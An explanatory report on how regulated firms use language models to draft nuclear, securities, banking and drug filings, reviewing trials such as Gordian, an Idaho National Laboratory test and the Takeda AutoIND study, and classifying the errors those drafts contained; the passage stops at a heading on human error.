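# When regulated firms use language models to write the filings regulators review

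## What do regulators rely on when they review a firm's filing?

A regulatory filing is a document that a firm submits to a government agency, either because the law requires it or because the firm wants an approval. Examples include an application to build a nuclear reactor, a listed company's annual report, and a bank's report about a customer's suspicious transfers. Firms now draft some of these documents with language models, the AI systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which produce text by predicting what comes next. Agencies mostly review what the firm has written about its reactor, accounts or customers, and ask questions about it before deciding. A false statement in the draft can therefore remain in the filing until the agency decides, unless someone has both a reason and the means to check it.

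### Why agencies work from the firm's own account

The firm runs the tests, surveys the site and keeps the ledgers, and some of what it knows is a trade secret. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues, 2026) describes how knowledge is divided in nuclear licensing. The applicant privately holds design data, proprietary methods and its internal reasoning about compliance, while the regulator privately holds precedents and deliberations. They share only the docket, the official file of the proceeding, and each side controls what it puts there. The regulator's decision has to be based on the docket, so it depends largely on what the applicant disclosed and how the applicant worded it.

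Redoing a firm's analysis would take an agency an unrealistic number of hours. Dave and colleagues report that NuScale Power spent over $500 million and 2 million hours of labour on the application to certify its reactor design. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimated that its review of a reactor project in Texas would take about 28,500 staff hours plus $1.3 million for contractors, according to its *Long Mott Generating Station Construction Permit Application Review Schedule and Resource Estimate* (2025). These are different designs seeking different approvals, so the ratio of about seventy applicant hours to one review hour is only a rough guide, but even a ratio of seven to one would rule out repeating the applicant's analysis.

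NRC staff also acknowledged in 1979 that they audited "only a sample" of the regulated activity. They had asked their regional offices whether any utility had endangered the public to save money. The offices knew of no case, but the staff said they could not guarantee that it had never happened. The NRC's administrative judges described the episode in the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Memorandum and Order* (2026) on the Texas project.

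The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees listed companies in the United States, says in *Filing Review Process* (2019) that its review is "not a guarantee that the disclosure is complete and accurate". The company and whoever helped it prepare the filing remain responsible for its completeness and accuracy.

### Three kinds of filing

Filings differ in when, if ever, an official reads them.

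When a firm applies for approval, the agency reviews the application before the firm can act. A company that wants to test a new drug in people sends the US Food and Drug Administration its animal results, manufacturing details and trial plan, and may begin after thirty days unless the agency objects. A company that wants to build a reactor must wait for a permit. In both cases, officials are reading about something that has not happened yet, so they depend even more on the applicant's description of it.

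A company's annual report, by contrast, goes first to investors, who trade on it, and the SEC's staff may read it later. The agency selectively reviews the reports of more than 7,400 companies, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General (2025), and reviews each company at least once every three years. A review may cover the whole report, only the financial statements, or a single issue. If the staff want a change or an explanation, they send a comment letter and the company answers in writing, but they close many reviews without sending one. A false sentence can therefore reach investors years before the staff review the report, and staff who are checking a single accounting question may still miss it.

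US law requires banks to file suspicious activity reports about transactions that look like money laundering or other crime. Banks send them to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, and seek nothing from the government in return. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) puts the year's total at 4.8 million reports, or about 13,000 a day. The reports go into a database that investigators search when they have a name or an account to look for.

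It is hard to establish how many suspicious activity reports anyone reads. Sources for BuzzFeed News, which worked from a large trove of them, believed that most go unread. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that law enforcement agencies accessed only about 5.4 percent of currency transaction reports between 2014 and 2023, but those are routine notices of large cash movements, so the figure does not carry over to suspicious activity reports. FinCEN counted more than 63.9 million searches of its data in fiscal 2025, and its figures imply that roughly one in ten new criminal investigations at the tax authority began with a suspicious activity report. Most reports could still go unread, since one search can run across millions of them without anybody opening them. If a report has the wrong name or lacks an account number, a search for the correct name or that number will miss it.

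### One application, from draft to permit

The Texas project is the most complete example of the process. Long Mott Energy, a subsidiary of Dow, wants to build four of X-energy's Xe-100 gas-cooled reactors at Dow's Seadrift site in Calhoun County.

The firm checks a filing before the regulator reviews it. The approval page of Long Mott Energy's *Quality Assurance Program Description* (2024) has lines for a preparer, a reviewer and an approver, who were a quality engineer, the firm's technology principal and its president. A page like this records who took responsibility for the document, but not which sentences the reviewer compared with a source.

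On 31 March 2025 Edward Stones, the president of Long Mott Energy, sent the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) the company's *Submittal of Construction Permit Application for Long Mott Generating Station* (2025) with a cover letter. The package has six parts, including a financial section, a preliminary safety analysis report, an environmental report of more than 1,000 pages and a set of requests for exemption from NRC rules. Signing a filing has legal consequences, often because the signer certifies that the contents are accurate, and the signer or the firm can be liable for that certification.

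The NRC then spent six weeks on an acceptance review, which checks whether an application is complete enough for staff to start reviewing it. An application full of confidently stated errors could pass this check. In its acceptance letter, the NRC confirmed that staff had enough information to begin, although some of the site data still came from regional sources and the firm had promised to supply site-specific data later (NRC, 2025).

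The agency assembled about forty people for the detailed review, including a seismologist, a hydrologist, fire protection engineers and a financial analyst. Much of their work was an audit, which here means examining the material behind the application. NRC's *Plan for a General Audit of the Long Mott Generating Station* (2025) called for the firm to put its supporting calculations in an electronic reading room that the firm ran. NRC staff could view the documents there but could not save, copy, download or print them. If a reviewer found something the agency needed for its decision, the firm had to submit it formally to the docket.

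The agency's reviewers formally get answers through requests for additional information, which the applicant must answer before the review goes on. NuScale's review produced about 4,000 of them. For Long Mott, the firm committed to answering any request within 30 days, but the staff seem to have gotten most of their answers through the audit. NRC's *Long Mott Generating Station Xe-100 Power Reactor Application Documents* lists eight supplements that the firm filed between August and December 2025 and no requests for additional information, though the list covers only key documents and the agency may have sent some. In *Long Mott Generating Station Construction Permit Application Review Status*, Muñiz (2026), the NRC's project manager, credited the audits with "significant progress" on the staff's questions. This approach is meant to save time, but it probably leaves a thinner public record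 of what the reviewers doubted, because the audit plan provides for a public summary and not for release of the exchanges themselves.

Meanwhile, San Antonio Bay Estuarine Waterkeeper, a local environmental group that opposed the application, asked for a hearing in August 2025. Hearings are hard to get because a challenger needs both standing, which the NRC presumes for people living within fifty miles of a proposed power reactor, and at least one claim that meets the agency's test. *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (Finan, 2025) lists the requirements for a claim, which must be within scope, material, backed by facts or expert opinion, and in genuine dispute with the application or the agency's review of it. The judges admitted part of one of the group's claims, which was about money.

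NRC rules require an applicant to show that it can pay for construction. Long Mott Energy, which had asked for an exemption from the strict version of that rule, wrote that a federal award covered 50 percent of the project's costs, but it did not attach the award. Waterkeeper checked the claim against X-energy's press releases, which put the award at $1.2 billion and the cost of the reactors plus a fuel factory in Tennessee at $4.75 billion to $5.75 billion. On those figures, the federal share is about 21 to 25 percent. Long Mott objected to "internet-sourced assumptions". The judges replied that X-energy had published the numbers itself, and said it was a close question whether to admit this part of the claim.

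The judges never ruled on whether the original sentence was accurate. After the firm filed supplements, they dismissed the admitted claims as moot because the text those claims challenged was no longer under review. In its *Answer Opposing San Antonio Bay Estuarine Waterkeeper's Petition for Discretionary Review* (2026), Long Mott Energy estimated that only about 15 percent of the exemption request's original wording survived. Waterkeeper lost, but an outside reader with a handful of press releases had got the firm to rewrite part of its filing.

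The NRC staff recorded their conclusions in a safety evaluation, which goes through three versions. The draft may contain large unresolved questions, the advanced version only minor ones, and the final version forms the basis for the decision. The schedule also included time for the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a standing panel of technical experts. The law requires a hearing even if nobody objects, and Long Mott's consisted of a staff presentation and up to three hours of public comment, according to the notice for NRC's *Mandatory Hearing for Long Mott Energy, LLC's Construction Permit Application*. The agency issued the permit in November 2026, the first for a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor in the United States in nearly 60 years, according to World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026). The permit covers only construction,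 and the firm must apply again to run the plant, according to World Nuclear News' *Licensing milestone for Texas SMR plant*, so a second review may still catch an error that the first one missed.

### Errors, and which of them matter

Language models can hallucinate, which means they write text that reads plausibly but is false or has no basis in any source. For example, a model might cite a soil survey that nobody carried out, or give a test result with the right units and a made-up value. Reviewers of human drafts seldom had to look for this kind of mistake, because an engineer may copy the wrong number but rarely invents the report it came from.

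The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation. The system first finds passages in a set of documents, such as the firm's own calculations and test reports, and then writes from them, usually with citations. A checker can look up the cited passages, but the text may still be wrong because the system may retrieve the wrong passage or misstate the right one.

A material error is an error or omission that could change the regulator's decision, and most errors in a long filing are not material. In the dispute over flooding at Long Mott, the firm had calculated the heights of several possible floods and designed the plant for the highest, 46.49 feet. Waterkeeper criticised the method behind some of the lower figures. The judges refused to hear the claim, reasoning that disputes about floods below the design level were not material to the staff's findings. Waterkeeper later argued that better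 inputs could push one of those floods above the design level, but Long Mott Energy replied that the group had raised this too late. An error in one of the lower figures would matter only if the correct figure exceeded 46.49 feet. A checker cannot tell whether an error is material from the sentence alone; she needs the calculation and some idea of what the decision depends on.

### Where someone can catch an error

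That can happen at three points: inside the firm before it files, when an outside opponent or reader reviews the filing, and at the agency.

The firm's reviewers have the best access. They can open every calculation and talk directly to whoever did it, but they share the firm's deadline and its wish for an approval. The agency's reviewers have no stake in the approval and can ask to see the underlying work, but they see it later and only in part. In Long Mott's case, they saw it on a screen they could not copy from. Agencies vary considerably in how many reviewers and what tools they have.

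Outsiders see the least of a filing because they get the public version, which omits the pages the firm has persuaded the agency to withhold. Waterkeeper obtained some sensitive material under a protective order, but it never asked for the confidential cost table, and it built its funding claim entirely from documents outside the application. This case is probably typical in that an opponent can catch a statement that conflicts with something already public, but not a hallucinated value deep in a proprietary calculation.

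An annual report has many outside readers, including analysts and short sellers who can profit from finding a falsehood, and their scrutiny partly makes up for the SEC's three-year review cycle. A suspicious activity report has no outside readers. The law forbids the bank to tell the customer that the report exists, so the person best placed to correct a false account of a transaction never sees it. If no investigator opens the report either, the only check on it is the one the bank does before filing.

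## How do firms draft filings with language models?

The best public account of AI drafting comes from the US Department of Energy (2026), which sponsored a trial in nuclear licensing. On 26 March 2026 the department announced that Gordian, a tool from the AI company Everstar, had produced 208 pages of a reactor licence application in one day. It said a team usually takes four to six weeks to do the same task.

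The task was to convert a safety case written for the Department of Energy into the form the NRC expects. The Department can authorise a demonstration reactor itself, based on a documented safety analysis, but a commercial reactor needs a licence from the NRC. A developer that has the Department's authorisation therefore has to rewrite its safety case to apply for a licence, and much of that work is finding the right passages and restating them.

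### The Gordian trial, step by step

The team first chose source documents, all written by experts. The main one was the preliminary safety analysis for a generic high-temperature gas reactor. The others were the safety analyses for the Idaho National Laboratory site and for DOME, a facility there for testing small experimental reactors. Gordian also had access to federal regulations and the NRC's document database, according to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026).

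Gordian drafts from these sources by retrieval-augmented generation. Experts control this process through "skill modules", written instructions for each step. The modules map the NRC's requirements onto the source material and set out what each section must contain. Under their cite-only rule, the model may state only what it can attribute to a source. The modules also include routines that make the system check its own draft before a person sees it.

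An expert then checked the output for accuracy, missing information, consistency and grammar. The department intends to keep having AI write the first draft and experts refine and review it.

A cite-only rule should leave a visible gap wherever the sources contain nothing. Gordian flagged missing and inconsistent information, and its chapter was incomplete where the preliminary safety analysis was incomplete. A department spokesperson told Nuclear News that this was "a direct reflection of the inputs, not a failure of the tool". That seems fair, since a flagged gap is much safer than an invented value. But the number of gaps the tool failed to flag also matters, and the department's announcement did not include it.

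The expert described the result as "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document". The reviewer probably meant a sound first version that still needs work, since the department plans to have experts refine these drafts. Engineers often use the term for something more finished, the first version they formally issue after internal checks, and Idaho National Laboratory numbers its own published reports that way.

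### Safety limits and operating ranges

Gordian did not reliably distinguish a parameter's safety limits from its operating range. The department did not mention this in its announcement, but its spokesperson acknowledged it to Nuclear News a week later.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reactor's coolant normally leaves the core at 700 to 750 °C and that the safety limit is 850 °C. If a fault adds 60 degrees before the reactor shuts down, the coolant reaches at most 810 °C, 40 degrees below the limit. If the draft mistakenly gives 850 °C as the top of the operating range, the same fault could take the coolant to 910 °C, and a reviewer who accepted that figure would be accepting a plant that can run with no safety margin. The opposite mistake, giving 750 °C as the safety limit, would make normal operation look close to a violation.

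The cite-only rule offers little protection against this error. Both numbers appear in the source documents with the correct units, so a checker who follows the citation will find 850 °C at the cited location. She will notice the error only if she reads enough of the surrounding text to see what the number is for. The error could easily be material, because the agency's decision depends on the margin between the two values.

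### How much the trial proves

Everyone who has vouched for the trial had a stake in it. The department sponsored the work, two of its national laboratories took part, Microsoft provided the cloud platform, and Everstar makes the tool. Everstar presented the trial as the first step in a plan to compress the nuclear industry's licensing, design, manufacturing and operations "by an order of magnitude". One unnamed expert gave the favourable verdict, and the department was still developing a rubric for grading Gordian's output when it announced the result.

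The time saving is probably real but smaller than the headline figure. The document took one day to generate, but that appears to exclude the hours experts spent writing the skill modules beforehand and checking 208 pages afterwards, and it certainly excludes the engineering analysis in the source documents.

Nobody filed the chapter with the NRC, because the reactor is a hypothetical design that the laboratory uses for studies. The trial also used only open documents, whereas a real developer's calculations are largely proprietary. The department plans a pilot with approved safety analyses from willing participants, which would require a secure environment. It also wants a reviewing agent to check drafts against NRC guidance before submission. Some researchers would go further and have AI agents exchange the regulator's questions and the applicant's answers.

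### Microsoft's drafting tool at Idaho National Laboratory

Another test at the same laboratory shows more about what goes wrong, because the researchers published their settings and their reviewers' complaints. Idaho National Laboratory had announced that it would use a Microsoft tool to generate the engineering and safety reports that accompany applications for construction permits and operating licences. In *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026) used a pre-release version of the tool to draft one chapter of a preliminary safety analysis for DOME, assuming that the facility would host the same kind of hypothetical gas reactor.

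The tool cuts the source documents into chunks of about 1,200 tokens by default (a token is a word or part of a word). It converts each chunk into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The user writes a prompt for each section of the chapter, and the tool retrieves the chunks that match the prompt most closely. Separate AI agents do the research, writing and reviewing, and another agent coordinates them.

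The user also decides how close a match must be. With a minimum relevance of 20 percent, the model added features that many nuclear plants have, such as decontamination facilities and secondary control centres, without a clear basis in the documents. At 100 percent, it stayed close to its sources but dropped useful details, including the wind and snow loads. With the largest chunks, the model repeated its account of the reactor building almost word for word. The researchers seem to have run most settings only once, and the output varies from run to run, so these findings are tentative.

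The errors in the draft were serious. The design document limits leakage from the containment building to 5,500 cubic centimetres per second at a given test pressure, but the tool wrote 10,500, which appears in none of the sources. Nuclear safety analysts who reviewed the chapter found mentions of boric acid control and emergency core cooling systems, which the design does not rely on. They also found a power of 600 megawatts, although the facility was built for reactors of up to 20 megawatts. Retrieval had not stopped the model from adding details typical of reactors in general.

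Other faults were easier to spot. Parts of the AI agents' conversations with each other ended up in the chapter because the software limited the number of turns and cut the conversations off midway. The embedding model could not read tables or images, where engineers had put many of the parameters. The feature for validating the whole document was not working at the time.

Some of these errors were due to an old model. The laboratory ran the tool on a government cloud that restricted it to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. When Sinha Roy and colleagues gave the same prompt for one section to ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, and to Claude Sonnet 4.6, both reported the leak rate correctly. On a scale of one to five, Claude averaged 5, ChatGPT 3.3 and the Microsoft tool 2.5. But ChatGPT left out the reactor protection system. Checking citations would not reveal this omission, because an omitted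 system has no citation. The comparison covered only one section, so it is weak evidence of how often the newer models would err across a whole application.

The analysts estimated that even the flawed draft would save about half the time needed to write the document by hand, but nobody timed them. The laboratory also did not produce an error rate. In its slides for an NRC workshop, *AI For Permitting*, it had proposed to "quantify error rates" and to have experts imitate regulators' questions, but Sinha Roy and colleagues describe their evaluation as qualitative.

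The 50 percent figure predates the test. When the Department of Energy announced the Gordian result, it cited a study on AI's potential to cut both drafting time and regulatory review by as much as 50 percent. The wording matches the laboratory's test plan, which Sinha Roy, Petrovic and colleagues (2025) wrote before the test and which has the same title as the later study. The analysts' estimate lends some support to the projection for drafting time, but the later study did not measure review times. The evaluation also omitted the mock review that the plan had called for, in which department staff would apply the criteria for real submissions.

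The laboratory nevertheless plans to use the tool for technical documents and safety analyses on an active project, a test bed called LOTUS. That will be a better test than a hypothetical reactor, because someone will have to take responsibility for the result.

### Nuclear companies

Reactor developers have a strong reason to want faster drafts because an executive order from President Trump requires the NRC to rule on an application for a new reactor within 18 months. Axios' *AI-nuclear partnership aims to streamline licensing* reports that the chief executive of Atomic Canyon, a start-up that builds AI for the nuclear industry, said the agency and the industry would need a lot of help to meet such deadlines.

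Microsoft makes the boldest claim, about Aalo Atomics, a reactor developer that uses its permitting tool. The headline of *Aalo Atomics sees 92% cut in permit time with Azure* (2026) presents the cut as already achieved, and Microsoft writes elsewhere that Aalo "has reduced" the permitting process by that amount. But the article itself says that Aalo "anticipates" going from four years to four months. That would be a cut of about 92 percent, so the headline figure appears to be the forecast restated as a result.

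Microsoft also writes that the tool helps Aalo "draft and continuously update nuclear permit applications". This suggests work on real applications, which would go beyond what the laboratory did, but it doesn't show how much AI-written text has reached a regulator. Aalo's own statement from a few months earlier, *Aalo Atomics Collaborates With Microsoft to Advance AI-driven Solutions in Nuclear* (Guidroz, 2025), reads more like an account of a pilot. It describes an initiative that had "rapidly iterated" on Microsoft's tool and AI agents.

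Announcements about AI in the nuclear industry often cover work other than drafting. Atomic Canyon's platform is in use at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, according to Axios' *Microsoft, Google and others seek to flip the nuclear-AI script*, but the company has mainly helped existing plants comply with regulations. Westinghouse and Google are working together mainly to make reactor construction repeatable. Counting every such partnership as AI drafting would greatly overstate how common AI drafting is.

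The companies and laboratories all stress that people stay in charge. Nelli Babayan of Microsoft said that a user can edit any section of a draft, by hand or with AI, and that "it's really up to the human". The firm therefore also decides how much to check. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) argues that the wider push to fast-track nuclear projects raises serious safety and oversight concerns. It criticizes the policy and doesn't test any drafting tool, but a firm rushing to meet a deadline may well do less of the checking that Babayan describes as optional.

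### Company reports

Esade's *When AI writes risk* describes a study of more than 5 million sentences from US companies' securities filings between 2019 and 2024. The sentences came from the risk-factor sections, where companies tell investors what could go wrong. The researchers found 38 percent more AI-generated sentences after ChatGPT launched in November 2022.

The 38 percent figure is a relative increase, not the share of sentences that AI wrote. A percentage increase also requires a starting level above zero, so the detection method was classifying some sentences as AI-generated before ChatGPT existed. Most of those were presumably human sentences that resembled a model's. The increase is decent evidence that companies have filed AI-assisted text, but we can't use it to determine how much of any report a model wrote.

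The sections with more AI involvement were shorter and easier to read, but also more standardised and less specific to the company. Trading volumes were lower and prices moved less after their release. Firms with little new to report may be more willing to leave the writing to a model, which would explain some of this pattern. The laboratory's analysts also found the Microsoft draft too general, because it described gas reactors as a class rather than the particular reactor they wanted described.

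*More Than Human*, a study of earnings calls from 2015 to 2024, found the opposite effect on investors. AI-generated language was widespread in these calls, in which executives present results to analysts, and it came with smaller errors in analysts' forecasts. The study's statistical tests suggested that the AI language caused the improvement. Companies write call remarks under different rules from risk sections, so both findings could be right. The calls are only indirect evidence that AI drafting has spread into filings.

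Counts of telltale phrases are even weaker evidence. The Decoder's *Corporate America's favorite ChatGPT phrase doubled twice since 2024* reports that the financial magazine Barron's searched press releases, SEC filings and call transcripts for the construction "It's not just a ___, it's a ___" and found it in about 46 documents in 2022 and 208 in 2025. People also use the phrase without a language model, and the counts combine filings with marketing.

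Surveys avoid the problem of detecting AI-written text by asking firms directly. The UK's Financial Reporting Council, which oversees company reporting, surveyed 70 preparers of company reports for *AI in Corporate Reporting* (2026). At least 54 percent were piloting or already using generative AI to draft narrative sections, while fewer than 40 percent were piloting or using it to detect errors. The survey groups pilots with established use, so some of these drafts may never have gone into a published report. Still, the results suggest that firms have taken up AI faster for writing than for checking.

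### Drug, environmental, utility and bank filings

Firms generally don't have to tell an agency that a language model drafted their filing. When firms don't disclose this, outsiders can only estimate how common the practice is from the text of the filings, so they need access to them.

It is hard to tell how often drug companies use language models to draft applications, because they submit much of the material in confidence. The drugmaker Takeda and the software company Weave have studied AI drafting of such material, but their study cannot show what the rest of the industry submits. The nearest large-scale measure comes from journal articles. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) compares how often 379 words associated with language models appeared in abstracts in 2022 and in 2025, and uses the increase to estimate how many papers had AI help. Some of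 the people who write journal articles also work on trial applications and study reports, and they probably use language models for those too. But drug companies have their own writing procedures and much more to lose from a false statement, so the share of filings written with AI help could be quite different.

Environmental reports and utility filings often go onto public dockets, as Long Mott's environmental report did. Researchers could apply the same word counts to them to estimate language model use across thousands of documents. The method would be of little use to an official reviewing a single report, because people may use the marker words too, and a firm can edit them out.

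Banks file so many suspicious activity reports that they have an obvious motive to automate them. A bank can say publicly that it uses a model to help draft them, but it can't publish the reports, so outside researchers can't count words in them to look for signs of a model. FinCEN has the reports and could do the count itself. But the count would show only that a model had probably helped with the wording, not whether an employee had checked the account of the transactions against the bank's records.

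## What errors do AI-drafted filings contain?

The most detailed public account of errors in AI-drafted filings comes from the drug industry. In *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing*, Eser, Gozin and colleagues (2025) tested a drafting tool called AutoIND on two applications to begin trials in people. The researchers came from Weave, which makes the tool, and from the drugmaker Takeda, which had filed the applications in June 2021 and January 2024. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared both, so Takeda already had finished, human-written versions.

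### The Takeda and Weave study

The researchers gave AutoIND the laboratory and animal studies behind each application and had it write the summaries again. The summaries cover pharmacology (what the drug does in the body), pharmacokinetics (how the body absorbs and clears it) and toxicology (what harm it does). The first application had 61 source reports (18,870 pages), and the second had 58 (11,425 pages).

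AutoIND produced the drafts in 3.7 and 2.6 hours. Takeda's experienced writers estimated that the same work takes about 100 hours by hand, which gives the study's headline saving of 97 percent. The researchers did not time the manual work. The tool's hours exclude the editing that the drafts still needed. They apparently also exclude the time a writer and an engineer spent adjusting the prompts using five reports from each application. The researchers did not score those reports.

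A regulatory writer then scored the drafts on seven qualities, each with several sub-criteria. The possible scores were 0 (not present), 1 (poor), 2 (acceptable) and 3 (fully compliant). The drafts scored 69.58 percent and 77.85 percent overall. A draft rated acceptable on every point would score 67 percent, so the drafts were, on average, slightly better than acceptable.

Scores varied widely around the averages. Correctness was above 89 percent in every summary. But the toxicology summaries, where a reviewer looks for reasons not to give the drug to people, scored only 32 and 59 percent for completeness. They scored 6.7 and 37 percent for emphasis, which measured how prominently the summaries presented the critical safety and efficacy findings. On the original scale, 32 percent is about "poor" and 6.7 percent is close to "not present".

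AutoIND's drafts were three to five times as long as the experts' versions, yet 35 percent of the summaries lacked essential parts of the study design. AutoIND included recipes for buffer solutions but left out the number of animals in each group. It wrote "at higher doses" where a reviewer would need the actual dose. Eser and colleagues estimate that 10 to 25 percent of the text needed revision. That seems low, since they also found that an editor would have to cut text in 70 to 80 percent of cases and reorder it in 60 to 70 percent.

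### Were there really no critical errors?

Eser and colleagues report finding no critical regulatory errors. They had defined a critical error in advance as a misrepresentation or omission likely to alter how a regulator interprets a drug's safety, efficacy or compliance.

One error was a wrongly attributed "no observed adverse effect level" (NOAEL). The NOAEL is the highest dose that caused no harm in an animal study, and companies use it to work out a safe first dose for people. The other error was leaving out the dose-formulation analysis, a mandatory check that the mixture given to the animals contained the intended amount of drug.

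AutoIND assigned no-observed-adverse-effect levels (NOAELs) to in-vitro studies, which use cells or tissue in a dish and therefore have no such level. It also left out the required dose-formulation analysis every time.

The paper addresses this conflict only through an expert panel that examined the drafts after the scoring. The panel said that no single error would "necessarily compromise regulatory acceptance", although the errors together would require an expert to step in. That standard is looser than the one the researchers had set, because an error can change how a reviewer interprets a safety result without causing the application to be rejected.

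Omitting the analysis of the drug mixture is harder to excuse than inventing NOAELs. A toxicologist would probably spot the invented NOAELs, and they would not affect the first human dose if the levels from the animal studies were right. But suppose a study reports no harm at 100 milligrams per kilogram, and the mixture contained only half the intended drug. The animals actually received 50 milligrams per kilogram, so a human dose calculated from 100 would be twice as high as it should be. The FDA could look for the analysis in the full study reports, which accompany the summaries, but a reviewer who relied on the summary would not know whether anyone had checked the mixture.

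The drafts therefore did contain critical errors by the researchers' own definition. The researchers also write that omissions made the documents "unsuitable for regulatory submission", which is hard to reconcile with the headline.

The study has other limits. A single assessor scored the drafts, and Weave and Takeda paid for the work. The Weave authors and most of the Takeda authors own shares in their respective companies, though the author credited with the expert analysis is a consultant with no shares in either. AutoIND ran on a 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI has long since superseded. Both drugs were large molecules from one therapeutic area, and nobody sent the drafts to the FDA to see what its reviewers would ask. Still, the unflattering details are probably reliable, since both companies had reason to leave them out.

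Takeda now uses Weave's system in 14 drug programmes, including to draft answers to regulators' questions, according to HLTH's *Weave Bio and Takeda Expand AI Regulatory Automation* (2026).

### Six kinds of error

An error can also change one important detail while leaving the sentence looking normal. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Detail Hallucinations in Long-Context Regulatory Understanding via Targeted Preference Optimization*, studied such errors by having models extract requirements from safety and environmental regulations. Their examples and the faults in the Takeda drafts suggest six kinds of error.

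The table lists the errors from easiest to hardest to notice for a reader who has the filing but not the data behind it. The examples come from Eser et al. and Liu et al., except for the court case.

| Kind of error | Example | What might give it away |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | A legal brief cites a case that does not exist | The reader looks for the source and cannot find it |
| Misplaced emphasis | A toxicology summary dwells on methods and gives the main findings little space | The findings are still on the page for a patient reader |
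| Wrong number or unit | A pressure limit of 70 megapascals becomes 70 bar, a tenth of the true value | Another page has a different figure, or the value is physically implausible |
| Real source misreported | A summary claims that a drug's effect grew with the dose when the study found no such pattern | The claim conflicts with results elsewhere in the filing |
| Wrong scope or condition | A rule for stationary storage becomes a rule for all storage | Usually nothing, unless the reader knows the rule |
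| Omission | A summary leaves out the results for the control group | Nothing, unless the reader knows to expect the missing item |

This order is a judgement, because neither paper tested what readers notice. The order also depends on the filing. Anyone can expose an invented court case by searching for it, but an outsider would find it much harder to show that an internal test report was invented. Omission comes last because the text contains no trace of what is missing. The dose-formulation analysis is an exception, because the rules require it and a reviewer with a checklist would notice it was missing, whereas no checklist would include an unexpected finding in one group of animals.

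Models can add claims that their sources do not support, even with retrieval-augmented generation. *Faithful by Design* (2026) tested three models on summaries of clinical trials. An annotator scored 51 pairs of outputs from one (a clear violation) to three (fully faithful). The models averaged 2.73 for handling statistics but 1.55 for avoiding unsupported claims.

Wrong numbers can come from the prompt as well as the sources. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the question described a hydrogen store operating at 75 megapascals. The regulation allowed 70, but the model gave the limit as 75, apparently copying the figure from the question, so its answer hid the violation. A firm drafting a filing could easily get the same error, since its prompts are likely to contain its own design values.

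Errors of scope and condition include changing "shall" to "should", which makes a duty sound like advice, and dropping the clause that specifies when a rule applies. Gordian's confusion of safety limits with operating ranges is also this kind of error, because it assigned the wrong role to a correct number.

Liu and colleagues also measured how often models made these detail errors. GPT-4o got 16 percent of the details wrong and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 18 percent. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model that anyone can download, got 28 percent wrong, and its error rate rose from 22 percent on the shortest inputs to 36 percent on the longest. It did worst on units and best on scope.

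These rates do not apply directly to filings. The models were reading regulations rather than drafting from a firm's data, and all of them are now old. Nearly half of the benchmark's documents were synthetic. For scope and conditions, the scoring compared the answer's wording with the key's, so it may have counted some harmless paraphrases as errors. The effect of length is more worrying, because no input exceeded about 64,000 tokens, while a drug application can have thousands of pages of source reports.

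### Do newer models make the same errors?

Newer models appear to have improved most on the errors that are easiest to check. In the Idaho laboratory's test, two newer models got the leak rate right where GPT-4o had not, but one of them left out the reactor protection system.

The closest recent test to the Takeda study comes from another vendor, MadeAi. *A Sentence-Level Assessment Framework for Evaluating AI-Generated Study Summaries*, which Viji Queen, Alisha and colleagues presented at a conference in November 2026, compared AI summaries of 38 published studies with expert summaries. The expert summaries came from clinical overviews, the documents in which a drug company interprets its evidence for a regulator. The AI summaries scored 87.4 percent overall, but of the 180 sentences, about 13 (7.2 percent) contained a critical inaccuracy and about 16 (8.9 percent) a critical omission. If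 each of these errors was in a different summary, about three quarters of the summaries would have had one.

The mistakes mostly involved results for subgroups of patients, subtle safety findings and the interpretation of outcomes, which are harder to notice than a wrong total. The abstract does not name the model, so the result applies to a product on sale in 2026 and may not reflect the best model available. The study's estimate of time saved is more realistic than the Takeda study's. The tool cut the effort of producing a first summary by 95.7 percent, but the saving fell to 47.8 percent once the researchers included the reviewer's checking.

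The most recent models still misreport real sources. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, asked models including GPT-6 Astra whether questions from newly accepted research papers had already been studied. When a model answered that an earlier paper had settled the question or come very close, it was wrong in 34 of 43 cases, because the earlier paper differed in several important respects. The equivalent in a filing might be an environmental report that cites a survey of a neighbouring site as though it covered the report's own site.

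The rate would be lower for ordinary citations, because Zyskind chose new questions, which left few genuine near matches for the models to find. When he had the models check the cited papers separately, they rejected 31 of the 34 wrong claims, so they could usually recognise the errors they had made while composing answers.

Omission and emphasis can also change a decision, even when every sentence is true. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had models condense part of large US companies' quarterly reports to about 4 percent of its length. They then asked other models whether the summary and the full text each supported a positive, neutral or negative view of the company. With summaries by GPT-5.4 mini, the two answers differed in 31.5 percent of cases. When the judging models reread the full text, their answers changed in 7 percent of cases.

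The summaries tended to keep the headline results and drop the caveats and comparisons that put them in context. This context made up 25 percent of the facts in the source but 9 percent of those in the summaries. When Lee and colleagues restored the missing context, 37 percent of the changed decisions returned to the original answer, compared with 16 to 19 percent when they restored other missing facts. Telling the model to preserve qualifiers also reduced the share of changed decisions from 31.5 to 21.2 percent.

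The readers in this experiment were AI models, and an experienced analyst might be less easily swayed. A firm drafting a single section may also have more room for caveats than these summaries allowed. But the written summaries in a drug application condense thousands of pages, so they could lose caveats in the same way.

Together, the newer tests suggest that models now get more individual facts right and that the remaining errors are increasingly about context. If so, the errors are shifting towards the types at the bottom of the table, which readers are least likely to notice. This conclusion is tentative because the tests used different tasks and scoring. Repeating the Takeda study with a current model would be a much better test.

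### Are people any better?

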